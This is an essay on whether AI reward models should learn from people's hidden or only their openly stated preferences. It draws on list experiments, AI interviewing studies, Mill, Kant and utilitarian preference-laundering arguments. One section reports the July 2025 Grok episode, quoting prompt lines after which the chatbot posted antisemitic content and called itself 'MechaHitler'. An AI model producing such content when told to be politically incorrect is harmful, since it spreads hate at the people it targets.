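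In principle, a researcher could tell views that people had been hiding from views they have newly adopted by running a list experiment before and after open opinion shifts. Suppose that 16 per cent of employees openly object to having a gay manager, and a list experiment estimates that 27 per cent privately do. A popular politician then makes the objection respectable, and the open share rises to 27 per cent. If a second list experiment still gives 27 per cent, the politician made people willing to state a view they already held. If it gives 38 per cent, the politician probably also persuaded some people to adopt it. With 1,000 people in each group, however, the margin of error for the change between two list experiments is about 12 points, so even an 11-point rise could be due to chance.

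A system that learned from the open answers before the speech would have missed the opinion of the 11 per cent of employees who were keeping quiet. Employees who formed that opinion only afterwards were not suppressing it earlier, because they did not yet hold it.

The Russian research includes a rough test of this kind. In a follow-up experiment, Chapkovski and Schaub found that 87 per cent of people who got most of their news from television said directly that they supported the war. When asked using the veiled method, their support was similar to everyone else's. If state television had persuaded its viewers, their private support should also have been higher. Chapkovski and Schaub take this as evidence that some people were conforming to what they saw as the acceptable opinion. The comparison is not conclusive, because people choose whether to watch television and viewers may differ from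 non-viewers in other ways.

The people who rate AI answers often face questions they have never considered, so they may have no private view to hide. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between people who answer without having any opinion and people who construct one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time. Another rater judged two differently worded requests for much the same help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and scored one at 100 for harmfulness and the other at 0.

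Averaging the ratings does not cancel out these inconsistencies. On a 100-point scale for harm, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, which helps explain why filtering the raters flipped 18.6 per cent of the verdicts. The original verdicts were not necessarily wrong, since some inconsistent raters may hold a permissive view and apply it erratically. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering the ratings would produce a better reward model.

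People without opinions who answer at random under both methods shrink the gap between the results of a list experiment and those of direct questions. Coffman and colleagues calculated how many participants would have to guess to explain their results, assuming that people were honest when asked directly and guessed only when the sensitive statement was in a list. About 25 per cent would have had to guess about being heterosexual and 35 per cent about a gay manager, but almost nobody about same-sex attraction. It is hard to see why guessing would vary so much between questions.

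Politeness could have a larger effect than guessing. Someone who has never thought about having a gay manager might say they would be happy with one because that is the courteous answer, then leave that statement out of their count when it appears in a list because it doesn't describe anything they feel. The experiment would wrongly count this person as privately unhappy about having a gay manager.

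### What people tell an AI interviewer

An interviewer can ask people why they hold a view, and AI systems have made it cheap to interview thousands of people. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI interviews about migration in Germany. The AI interviewer told people there were no right or wrong answers, asked an open question, and followed up on what they said. Participants found the conversation relaxed and the interviewer impartial, and most thought it captured their views better than a standard survey.

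Wuttke and colleagues show the method's promise with three imaginary people who give the same anti-immigration answer on a survey scale. One has struggled to find a flat and blames the housing shortage. Another speaks warmly of immigrant colleagues but distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration. The third has little to say and turns out to have absorbed the opinion from their family. A list experiment would count all three the same, though a designer would probably want to treat them differently.

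The real interviews also showed differences that a scale would miss. Supporters of Germany's Social Democrats and Free Democrats had fairly similar average scores on a scale of attitudes to immigration. But social cohesion accounted for 19 per cent of what the Social Democrats' supporters talked about, compared with 9 per cent for the Free Democrats' supporters.

People can feel comfortable in an interview without being candid, however. Wuttke and colleagues did not compare the interviews with a veiled survey, so nobody knows whether people revealed views they would normally hide. The favourable ratings also leave out many people who gave up. The researchers could analyse interviews from only 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to one, because some did not finish and technical problems made other records unusable. Many who did finish said they would prefer a standard survey next time. An interviewer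 also learns only the reasons people choose to give, so someone hostile to immigrants could talk about housing as a more acceptable reason.

People who speak freely to a chatbot may reveal more than they meant to. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, used a chatbot to interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. The chatbot asked for concrete personal stories, and people supplied names, employers, places and dates. Some participants could edit their transcripts afterwards. Transcripts edited without help ended up with slightly more identifying details than before. When an AI system flagged risky passages and suggested changes, people cut those details by 41 per cent.

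Everyone in the study spoke to a chatbot, so it does not show that people would have told a human interviewer less. But it does point to a drawback of replacing a list experiment with an interview. The total in a list experiment almost never exposes anyone, whereas a transcript attaches a sensitive opinion to details that could reveal who the speaker is. Li and colleagues warn that AI agents with web search can now easily identify people from such details. A Russian who opposes the war could therefore have good reason to say nothing.

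An interview can also change the opinion it is supposed to measure. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,243 US adults recruited through CloudResearch, an online survey platform. Participants gave their views on tariffs and on whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally. Some then explained their answers to an AI interviewer, some answered a single written question about why they held their position, and some gave no explanation. Participants answered the original questions again later in the survey.

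Explaining an opinion to the AI made people's later answers slightly more extreme. On a seven-point scale, they moved away from the midpoint by an average of 0.064 of a step on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, relative to people who gave no explanation. The immigration figure is equivalent to about 6 in every 100 people moving one step. The plain written question had nearly the same effect on immigration, at 0.057, although that result could be chance. The polarisation may therefore come from having to justify an opinion rather than from anything particular to AI.

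The order of the questions made a larger difference. Participants who spoke to the AI before giving any answer on the scale were more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, by about a third of a step, but their views on tariffs did not differ. The conversation may have changed their private view by bringing new considerations to mind, or it may have changed only their stated view, because they gave the answer that seemed more acceptable after discussing the subject with an interviewer. Austin and colleagues say there is no clear way to decide which answer reflects the true attitude.

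To help separate these explanations, a researcher could interview a random half of a sample and then give everyone the same list experiment. If the interview had only made people more careful about what they said, the veiled estimates for the two halves should match. Frye and colleagues note that list experiments remain useful for comparisons like this, since undercounting should affect both halves about equally. But with 1,000 people in each list group, the comparison would have the same 12-point margin of error, so a smaller change in opinion could easily go undetected.

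## Two ways to avoid sorting: accept every private view, or only what people say in public

A designer who can't tell dissent from prejudice could avoid sorting them by having the system learn either from every private view or only from views that people will defend in public. Neither rule requires the designer to judge whether a view is right, which is an advantage over the screening test for InstructGPT's contractors. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill gave influential arguments for both rules, in books published two years apart.

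### Why a designer might want to hear everything

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that being sure an opinion is false does not entitle anyone to silence it. The opinion may be true, and people who refuse to hear it are treating their own certainty as if it were absolute certainty, which Mill calls an assumption of infallibility. He accepts that people have to act on their best judgment without being infallible, but thinks a judgment deserves trust only if others have been free to challenge it. An opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it is a reasonable guide to action, but its survival does not justify forbidding further attempts. Mill adds that silencing even a false opinion does harm, because people who never hear their own beliefs challenged tend to forget the reasons for them.

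Mill worried about social pressure as well as the law. He writes in the same chapter that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". An employer who can take away someone's living can silence them almost as well as a jailer. A designer who filters hidden views out of training data is in a similar position to Mill's censor. The designer's mistakes may be harder to correct, because people who use the model may never find out which views were removed.

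Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that people who misstate what they want also keep quiet about the facts and arguments behind their preferences. Others then have less to learn from, and after a generation or two people may no longer think of ideas that nobody dared to express.

The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), explains how silence among well-meaning people makes listeners more suspicious of those who still speak. Listeners use a person's words to guess at their values. Once a remark is associated with bad values, people with good values avoid it for fear of being misjudged, and it becomes a more reliable sign of bad values. Suppose that 100 people doubt a policy, 80 because they worry about its effects and 20 because they dislike the group it helps. If all of them speak, 20 per cent of the speakers are hostile. If 60 of the well-meaning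 people fall silent but only 5 of the hostile ones do, the figure rises to 43 per cent. A system that learned only from public statements would then overestimate the link between doubting the policy and disliking the group.

One of Loury's examples is Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, who tried in a 1988 speech to explain why so many Germans had admired Hitler. Many listeners took the explanation for sympathy, and he resigned the next day.

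The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* (2021), compares a society's shared evidence to a common resource that individuals can deplete. Someone who withholds an awkward fact protects their own reputation, but everyone is worse off for not knowing it. Even people who reason perfectly will then be misled. Suppose there are ten equally good studies of whether a policy works, four favourable and six unfavourable. Each favourable study doubles the odds that it works, and each unfavourable one halves them. A reader who starts at even odds should end at 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. If the researchers behind four of the unfavourable studies keep quiet, the same reader will end at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

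Another argument for accepting every private view does not depend on whether any of them are true. In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), which argues against the secret ballot, Brennan and Pettit describe a "preference ideal" on which a vote should reflect everything the voter cares about, including private interests. Utilitarians can support this ideal because adding up such votes should identify the option that satisfies people most. Libertarians can support it because no one person may choose the government, and counting what each would have chosen is the next best thing. A designer who discards some preferences because they seem ugly denies the people who hold them an equal say.

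Mill, Loury and Joshi give a designer good reason to find out what the researcher with the unpopular claim believes, and why. They give much less reason to let hostility to a minority affect a reward model. Hostility isn't a claim that might turn out to be true, and a labeller's choice between two answers includes no argument to rebut. The preference ideal supports counting the hostility, but only by assuming that every want equally deserves to be satisfied, which is the point in dispute.

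The rule is also hard to carry out, since a list experiment can't supply the individual choices from which a reward model learns.

### The Grok episode

An episode in July 2025 looks like a test of what happens when a developer stops filtering out taboo opinions. According to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*, on 6 July Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By 8 July Grok was producing antisemitic posts. It answered a photo of eight Jewish men with antisemitic rhymes, proposed Hitler as the best person to deal with a user who had a Jewish-sounding name, and called itself "MechaHitler".

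xAI apologised and blamed a different change. In the statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown xAI Apologizes After 16 Hour Rampage Echoing Extremist Posts*, the company traced the problem to an update in the code around the bot, separate from the underlying language model, that was active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, by xAI's account, outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

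xAI's engineers ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they identified. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last told it to reply just like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Only one of these concerns taboos, and the instruction of 6 July is not among them. xAI even kept a version of that instruction afterwards. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports, the revised prompts still tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided that empirical evidence supports them and not just anecdotes.

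This may not be the full explanation. The Decoder calls it a flimsy excuse and notes that xAI discloses little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably also played a part.

On either explanation, the episode is poor evidence about what people privately want. Nobody had asked X's users for their private views. xAI said Grok was imitating the posts in front of it, and people who write extremist posts are not a representative sample. The posts were also public, so a system that learned from everything people say in public could have picked up the same material, unless it excluded people who posted under false names or only to audiences who agreed with them.

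The episode is better evidence about instructions. A well-supported but unwelcome finding and a racial slur can both offend people, so a system that treats offence as unimportant cannot tell them apart. xAI's revised prompt adds a condition about evidence, which is itself a sorting criterion, although a loose one, because people can often cite a statistic in support of a bigoted claim.

### Mill's case for open voting

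Two years after *On Liberty*, Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* that people should normally vote in public. The two positions are compatible, because a person who argues for an opinion leaves others free to reject it, whereas a voter exercises power over them. Mill therefore regarded a vote as a trust, like a juror's verdict, and thought the public was entitled to see how each voter used it. An AI labeller's rating is similar to a vote in this respect, because it helps determine the answers strangers receive.

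Mill thought that many voters have one set of preferences on private grounds and another on public grounds, and would like to admit only to the second. He thought they were more likely to vote from malice, personal rivalry or "the interests or prejudices of class or sect" when the ballot was secret. Making votes public can also protect people with little power from people who have more. Mill's example is women, who could not vote. If Parliament were considering tougher penalties for men who beat their wives, or property rights for married women, he thought a man's wife and daughters would be entitled to know which side he supported.

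People who must account for their conduct will avoid what they can't decently defend, even if their audience is no wiser or better than they are. Mill also expected sincere dissenters to speak, because people who know they will be blamed usually act only from settled conviction. If so, publicity would remove spite and leave dissent intact, which is what a designer wants.

The tweet experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues give reason to doubt this. People who had already joined a campaign were more willing to support it publicly when they had social cover, so at least some people with sincere opinions were keeping quiet to avoid being misjudged. Mill might reply that their convictions were weak, but a designer would still want to know about them.

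### How having to give reasons filters out spite

Brennan and Pettit rebuild Mill's case on the assumption that voters mostly care about their own income and social standing. They point out that a single vote almost never decides a large election. Take a voter who would be $12,000 better off under one candidate and who has, on generous assumptions, a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the result. The financial value of voting for that candidate is

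$12,000 × 1/12,000 = $1

Almost any other motive, such as a wish to be on the winning side or to vent anger at some group, can outweigh a dollar. This is also a problem for accepting every private view, because an anonymous answer may not reflect what a person wants to happen. A labeller may also have little at stake in any one rating, especially if they never use the finished model.

Brennan and Pettit argue that under open voting, the desire for approval would push people towards the common good. A voter who expects questions from friends and colleagues needs an answer ready. "It suits me" gives other people no reason to vote the same way, and "I wanted to hurt them" persuades only those who share the spite. If the voter's acquaintances have varied interests, the only reasons likely to satisfy all of them concern something that matters to everyone. The easiest way to have such a reason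 is to vote for whatever one thinks is best for society.

Under their modest practical proposal, several people would enter the polling station together, and each would walk to one booth to vote for A or another to vote for B. Officials would keep no record of individual votes. Nobody could choose to vote secretly, because people would use that option to avoid defending their vote.

Voters might copy their friends' opinions, or invent a public-spirited excuse for a selfish vote. Brennan and Pettit reply that most people know too many different kinds of people to please them all, and that friends usually see through excuses. The reply about excuses looks too confident, given that audiences in the tweet experiments judged people less harshly because of a single word that the researchers had assigned at random.

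The political theorist Jon Elster argues that even insincere excuses can do some good. He calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy. Naurin describes the mechanism in *Taking Transparency Seriously*. If at least a few people in politics are genuinely impartial, they can establish a norm against openly selfish arguments. Self-interested people then imitate impartiality to protect their reputations, and the arguments they adopt affect the positions they take. Elster adds that speakers must be consistent or others will notice the pretence. If the employee who disapproves of a gay manager complains in public only about the manager's inexperience, they will find it awkward to object when the next gay candidate has twenty years' experience.

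Naurin described this effect as empirically untested and identified two conditions that matter for sorting. Publicity only activates a norm against selfishness that already exists, and it depends on how varied the audience is. A speech to a thousand like-minded members is less public than one to fifty people who include opponents and independent experts. Where everyone despises the same minority, speaking publicly will not make anyone ashamed of that contempt.

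### Kant's test and Nagel's reticence

Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the person doing it could not announce the principle behind it without defeating their own purpose. Anyone can apply the test in their imagination, without a real audience. An employer who secretly rejects every applicant from a minority would probably fail it, because the applicants could go elsewhere or challenge the policy if the employer announced it.

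Kant accepted that the test also condemns a secret rebellion against a tyrant. If the rebels announced their plan, the tyrant would stop them, so they act wrongly even though the tyrant deserves to fall. The same reasoning would condemn a citizen who secretly helps others avoid fighting in an unjust war. It wouldn't condemn the citizen's private opposition to the war, because the test applies to actions, not opinions.

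Kant also recognised that a principle can pass the test and still be unjust, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their intentions. A majority strong enough to mistreat a minority can openly declare its intention and still succeed, so the test is hardest on the people who most need secrecy.

Thomas Nagel defends leaving hidden views out of public life for a different reason. In *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, Nagel argues that hostility, contempt and envy are so common that people could not cooperate if they had to respond to all of them. He describes two writers at a party, one of whom has recently published an unfavourable review of the other's book. Both know about the review, but they avoid a fight by talking stiffly about real estate instead. When people leave something unacknowledged,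 they can also leave it out of their collective decisions, even if everybody knows about it.

Unlike Mill, who wanted public scrutiny to improve people, Nagel wants to protect them from too much of it. Gardner explains in *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays* that Nagel would rather liberals left other people's illiberal private attitudes alone than tried to replace them by moralising. A designer who followed Nagel would not use list experiments or AI interviews to look for hidden prejudice, and would exclude any that came to light from collective decisions.

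But the same reticence can keep a legitimate grievance out of public discussion. As Gardner notes, Nagel recognises that people have used appeals to privacy to hide terrible abuses. Hanson objects that many of the conflicts Nagel wants to avoid exist only because of other social norms, and that silence lets people with loyal allies evade rules they expect others to obey. The gay man in the hostile town would have less to fear from exposure if the town dropped its norm against homosexuality, and his silence makes that less likely.

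### The case for the secret ballot

Manin argues in *Open Voting in General Elections* that open voting would not realistically make voters answer to the public as a whole, as its supporters imagine, because nobody would look up the votes of millions of strangers. A voter's choice would be checked by relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who are no less selfish or malicious than the voter. Candidates would also check whether people they had rewarded or threatened had voted as agreed. Rich people would gain the most influence because they have the most to offer or withhold.

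Having to speak in public tends to silence vulnerable people first. Someone with savings and a secure job can express contempt for a minority and withstand the disapproval, while a tenant who depends on a landlord's goodwill may not risk even a mild complaint. The views that remain are those the audience likes and those whose holders can withstand its disapproval, and neither popularity nor a secure income is a sign that a view is free of prejudice.

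Mill accepted part of this. He thought secrecy was justified when powerful people could coerce a large proportion of voters, as in the late Roman republic, and conceded that English landlords and employers had posed this danger thirty years earlier. But he believed the danger had since declined and that voters' own selfishness was now the greater evil. Parliament disagreed and introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Brennan and Pettit make a similar exception for places where intimidation persists, such as Northern Ireland in 1990. They also admit in a footnote that social pressure may be undesirable in closed, homogeneous communities, like the one the gay man lives in.

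Fear can distort public votes even among politicians. In the French constituent assembly of 1789, radical deputies insisted on roll-call votes, which let spectators identify the radicals' opponents and circulate lists of their names in Paris. Many deputies spoke and voted against their convictions. Ordinary people may abstain instead, as many did in the public votes at Berkeley on transgender athletes.

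Voters are also less selfish in secret than Mill feared. Brennan and Pettit cite research by Kinder and Kiewiet, who found that Americans voted based on how well the government had managed the national economy, not on their own finances. This is only slightly reassuring about prejudice, because a voter can care about the nation's prosperity and still dislike some of its people.

Lever (2007) argues in *Mill and the Secret Ballot* that secrecy is more than a precaution against coercion, because privacy is central to democratic citizenship. On this view, people are entitled to form and act on a political judgment without having to justify it to their neighbours. Mill would object that their votes affect those neighbours too.

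*Open-Secret Voting* (Vermeule, 2015) proposes that a group take both an open and a secret vote and treat one as a second opinion on the other. A developer could do the same with ratings by asking labellers to make some choices anonymously and others under their own names, with reasons, then looking for questions on which the results differ. This would show where people might be hiding something, but the developer would still have to decide which answer the model should learn from.

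### The six cases under each rule

The table assumes that the gay man's desires, the citizen's opposition to the war and the Democrat's opinion of police cuts deserve to be heard, and that the unwanted hostility to a minority does not. The other two cases are more debatable.

| Case | Accept every private view | Accept only avowed views |
|---|---|---|
| Gay man in a hostile town | Partly wrong: includes his desires, but also his shame | Wrong: leaves out his desires |
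| Citizen who opposes a war | Right | Wrong |
| Employee who disapproves of a gay manager | Wrong if the view is prejudice | Wrong if the view is dissent |
| Democrat who opposes police cuts | Right | Wrong, unless social cover lets them speak |
| Researcher with an unpopular claim | Right to hear it, but a bare opinion includes no evidence | Wrong: nobody can test or rebut the claim |
| Person who wishes they felt no hostility to a minority | Wrong | Right |

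Accepting only openly stated views produces more errors in the table, partly because more of the six cases involve dissent than prejudice. Adding cases of prejudice would make the rule look better, but only if the surrounding community disapproved of the prejudice, because the rule doesn't exclude views that people state openly. Republicans in the survey by Coffman and colleagues opposed same-sex marriage almost as often openly as under the veil, so a system using this rule would have learned most of that opposition.

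The employee's case shows how much the rule depends on social fashion. If a popular politician made the objection respectable, employees who had kept quiet about it might speak up. A system that accepted only publicly stated views would then start learning from people it had ignored the week before, although neither their opinion nor their reasons had changed. Accepting every private view avoids this inconsistency, but it always gives the employee with a religious conviction the same weight as the one with simple contempt.

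The gay man does worst under the rule that accepts only what people say in public. His neighbours say freely what they think of gay people, so the system would record their views and none of his.

The person with the unwanted hostility has two conflicting private views, the hostility itself and the wish to be rid of it. A system can't satisfy both, and a rule that accepts every private view doesn't determine which should prevail.

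## Sorting by content: what the preference is about

A designer could exclude views according to their subject matter, instead of accepting every private view or only avowed ones. Economists and philosophers worked out such rules long before anyone trained a reward model, because utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy produces the most total welfare, has the same problem. If welfare means getting what one wants, the wishes of enough people who want to hurt a minority can outweigh the minority's wish to be left alone.

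### Leaving out malice, or everything about other people

The economist John Harsanyi refused to count antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. As Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Harsanyi reasoned that utilitarians care about other people's wishes out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. He excluded only the hostile part of a sadist's personality, so a sadist's wish for food or shelter still counts as much as anyone's.

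The philosopher Ronald Dworkin excluded more. He ruled out what he called external preferences, which are about what other people should have or do, and counted only personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. In his example, a white applicant might favour a law school's policy of excluding Black applicants because it improves the applicant's own chances, or because the applicant despises Black people. Dworkin would count the wish for better chances and ignore the contempt. He would also ignore moral disapproval of homosexuality or contraception, and even a friendly wish to see people like oneself succeed.

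Suppose that 60 residents of a town each gain 1 unit of welfare from seeing a minority of 40 kept out of the park, and the 40 each lose 1. Counting everything gives

(60 × 1) − (40 × 1) = +20

so the town should exclude the minority. The gain comes entirely from what happens to other people. Without it the total is −40, and the park stays open to everyone. Harsanyi's rule gives the same answer if the pleasure comes from ill will.

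Reducing the weight of external preferences would not be enough. At a tenth of their normal weight, the pleasure of 60 residents is worth only 6, but the pleasure of 500 would be worth 50 and would outweigh the minority's loss. Chang makes a similar point against the philosopher R. M. Hare, who replied to examples about Nazis by arguing that no real Nazi hated Jews intensely enough for persecution to maximise welfare. However mild the hatred, the total would favour persecution if there were enough persecutors for each victim.

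Dworkin's rule handles the case of the gay man in the hostile town better than either blanket rule. It counts his desires about his own life and excludes his neighbours' disapproval, which is about his life rather than theirs. The rule is less helpful with his shame, because it would also count a wish to stay single out of shame, which is a preference about his own life.

Personal and external preferences are hard to distinguish because, as Chang points out, Dworkin never specifies what a "good" is. If a park without the minority is a good that the 60 residents enjoy, their preference becomes personal and the total goes back to +20. Chang suggests limiting goods to something like a person's own sensory or physical experiences. But Chang would count a wish not to encounter pornography as a reason to restrict public displays of it, because that wish is about one's own experience. The residents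 could describe their wish not to encounter the minority in much the same way.

### Is it fair to ignore part of what someone wants?

Dworkin argued that counting external preferences makes a person's prospects depend on how much other people respect or like them, and he called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving such preferences out is undercounting, since it ignores something their holders care about. Chang sides with Hart on this point, because the preferences only look double-counted to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count.

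Dworkin also considers a Nazi who wants Aryans' preferences to carry more weight than Jews'. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so Dworkin thinks they contradict themselves if they treat the Nazi's theory as one more preference to satisfy. Chang finds no strict contradiction, since a person can think a theory false and still count the wishes of those who believe it. Dworkin's argument would also exclude the preferences of egalitarians who are not utilitarians. But Chang agrees that utilitarians who counted political preferences would be in an odd position, tallying support for theories they consider mistaken and sometimes sacrificing people's own interests to those theories.

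Chang's own defence is that an impartial observer who cared equally about everyone would give no weight to a preference that expresses unequal concern. This is a reasonable basis for a rule, but it isn't neutral. Someone who thinks their own nation or faith deserves special concern has no reason to accept the observer's premise of equal concern, so a designer who relies on it takes a side on one moral question.

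### Filtering what goes in or what comes out

The political philosopher Robert Goodin used the term "laundering" for removing preferences before they count towards a collective decision. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, he distinguishes two kinds of filter. An output filter, such as a constitutional right to use the park, removes certain options whatever people want. An input filter leaves certain preferences out of the total, so the residents' pleasure is not counted.

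The difference matters even when both filters keep the park open. With only an output filter, the residents' hostility can still affect every decision the right doesn't cover, such as which side of the park gets the entrance. Goodin's main objection is that a government disrespects people by weighing others' wish to degrade them, even if it then decides in their favour. He proposes that legislatures ban racist justifications from debate, as they already ban insults between members. He admits this would be little more than a polite fiction, because members could still vote as their constituents wished, but he thinks the gesture would protect people's dignity.

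A developer who forbids a finished model to insult a minority is using an output filter. If the reward model has learned from labellers who dislike that minority, the language model may give members of the minority colder or less helpful answers, which a ban on insults would not catch. An input filter would keep the prejudiced ratings out of the reward model, but the developer would first have to identify them.

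Goodin tries to justify laundering preferences by appealing to people's own wishes rather than imposing a moral standard on them. People sometimes choose in ignorance, and correcting for this serves what they really want. They may also agree to stop meddling in other people's lives if others stop meddling in theirs. Even a sadist has an implicit reason to want the law to respect human dignity, because humiliating a person is satisfying only if the victim has dignity to lose.

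These arguments are weakest where a minority most needs them. The residents who want the park to themselves may take no interest in anyone's dignity. Goodin concedes that a majority gains little from a bargain with people too few to interfere with it. The heterosexual majority in the hostile town, for example, will probably never need the gay man's forbearance. Goodin thinks only moral principle can explain why majorities put up with rules that protect such small groups.

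### How the same rule silences abolitionists

Suppose that a country has 90 free citizens and 10 slaves. Abolishing slavery would cost each citizen 1 unit in higher prices and lost income. Sixty of the citizens also want abolition for the slaves' sake and value it at 2 each, while each slave would gain 5. Counting everything gives

−(90 × 1) + (60 × 2) + (10 × 5) = +80

so the country should abolish slavery. But the citizens' concern for the slaves is a preference about what other people should have. Without it the total is

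−(90 × 1) + (10 × 5) = −40

and slavery continues. The rule that opened the park to the minority has also deleted the opinion of everyone who objected to slavery on someone else's behalf.

Much dissent is about what happens to other people. A citizen may oppose a war because of what the army is doing to civilians abroad, and a Democrat may oppose police cuts because they worry about burglaries in poorer neighbourhoods. Dworkin's rule would count any fear the citizen had of being conscripted, or the Democrat had of being burgled, but not their concern for anyone else.

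Harsanyi's exclusion of malice avoids the problem if the abolitionists act from sympathy, because he treated sympathy as a personal preference. He did not count moral preferences, however, so the total would include the preferences of citizens who pitied the slaves but not of those who opposed slavery as a sin. Chang notes that Harsanyi later endorsed Dworkin's broader rule, which also excludes sympathy.

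Dworkin could reply that a slave has a right to freedom however the preferences add up. But he defends individual rights partly as protection against majorities who act on external preferences, and here the slaves need protection from the citizens' personal preference for cheap goods and higher incomes. A right to freedom would have to rest directly on the idea, which Dworkin also holds, that everyone is owed equal concern and respect. The content of the citizens' preferences would then no longer matter.

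Chang replies that external preferences should count when everyone agrees on a change and be excluded when people disagree. This rule comes from a puzzle by the economist Amartya Sen about a prude, a lewd reader and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The lewd reader wants to read it and the prude doesn't. But the prude would rather read it than let the lewd reader enjoy it, and the lewd reader would rather have the prude read it uncomfortably than have the book. If only personal preferences count, the lewd reader should get the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it. Chang thinks they should be free to agree to that, since nobody else has to sacrifice anything for it.

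Chang's rule still doesn't favour abolition. Thirty citizens would lose 1 each and gain nothing they care about, so support for the change isn't unanimous and the total stays at −40. The abolitionists could buy their agreement. Each abolitionist would gain 1 overall, so if each gave up slightly more than half of that, the thirty would be better off too and the rule would favour abolition. The slaves' freedom would then depend on whether other people could afford to pay those who benefit from slavery.

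Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, offers a different compromise, which discounts suspect welfare without ignoring it. He first finds the option that would be best if only acceptable sources of welfare counted. He then rules out any option that would leave someone worse off than that one, counting all their welfare. Of the remaining options, the best is the one with the highest total welfare from every source. In his example, Robert and Maria will listen to the same music, and each may get suspect pleasure from what the other has to hear.

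| Music | Acceptable welfare (Robert, Maria) | All welfare (Robert, Maria) | Total of all welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 120 |
| Opera | 60, 0 | 120, 70 | 190 |
| Jazz | 0, 0 | 50, 150 | 200 |

Disco is best if only acceptable welfare counts. Jazz has the highest overall total, but it leaves Robert with 50, less than the 60 he would get from disco, so Vallentyne rules it out. Opera makes both of them better off than disco, so he chooses it.

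Vallentyne's rule keeps the park open, because excluding the minority would make 40 people worse off for the sake of suspect pleasure. Its effect on slavery depends on which sources of welfare are suspect, which he deliberately leaves to the theory that uses the rule. If concern for other people is suspect, keeping slavery produces the most acceptable welfare, and abolition would leave 30 citizens worse off than they would be under slavery. Vallentyne observes that compensation is nearly always possible in real life, but requiring it has the same drawback here as it does for Chang. Both compromises protect people from losses relative to a starting point chosen without counting the abolitionists' concern, and here that starting point is slavery.

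The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, whom Chang quotes, proposed excluding only those external preferences that deny people's equal worth. This rule gives the right answer in both examples, since the abolitionists affirm the slaves' worth and the park's residents presumably deny the minority's. Its implication for the employee who disapproves of a gay manager is less clear. Another legal scholar, Larry Alexander, notes that people can believe heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality without thinking that anyone has less moral worth. If the employee sincerely holds that belief, Baker's rule would let their disapproval count. Alexander still considers such a preference immoral, but a designer who agreed would need a further moral judgment to exclude it.

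### Hidden beliefs about facts

None of these rules fits the researcher with the unpopular claim, because a belief about how the world is isn't a preference. We may not be able to use truth as the test for which hidden beliefs to bring into the open, because when people keep quiet, the evidence that remains can mislead, as in Joshi's example of the ten studies.

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, show how large this problem can be. They interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo, then chose ten of those conclusions. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychologists at 133 leading American universities to an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least some of it. For each conclusion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would be to share their view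 at a professional event, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it. The table gives the averages for five of the ten.

| Conclusion | Confidence that it is true | Reluctance to share one's view | Wish to discourage research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually coercive behaviour evolved because it benefited some men | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 | 9 |
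| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
| Genetic differences explain at least 10 per cent of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
| Demographic diversity at work often worsens performance | 21 | 26 | 9 |

The professors disagreed strongly, which the averages do not show. For every conclusion, at least one professor was completely certain it was true and another was completely certain it was false. A designer who wanted to admit only true beliefs could not determine which ones were true by asking the experts.

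For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who were more confident that the conclusion was true were also more reluctant to speak, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. The exception was discrimination against Black people, where professors who doubted the conclusion were more reluctant. One side held back more in each case, so a system that learned from conference talks and published articles would probably overestimate how much psychologists agree. Tenured and untenured professors scored almost exactly the same on self-censorship, perhaps because tenure doesn't protect them from the social media attacks and ostracism they feared most.

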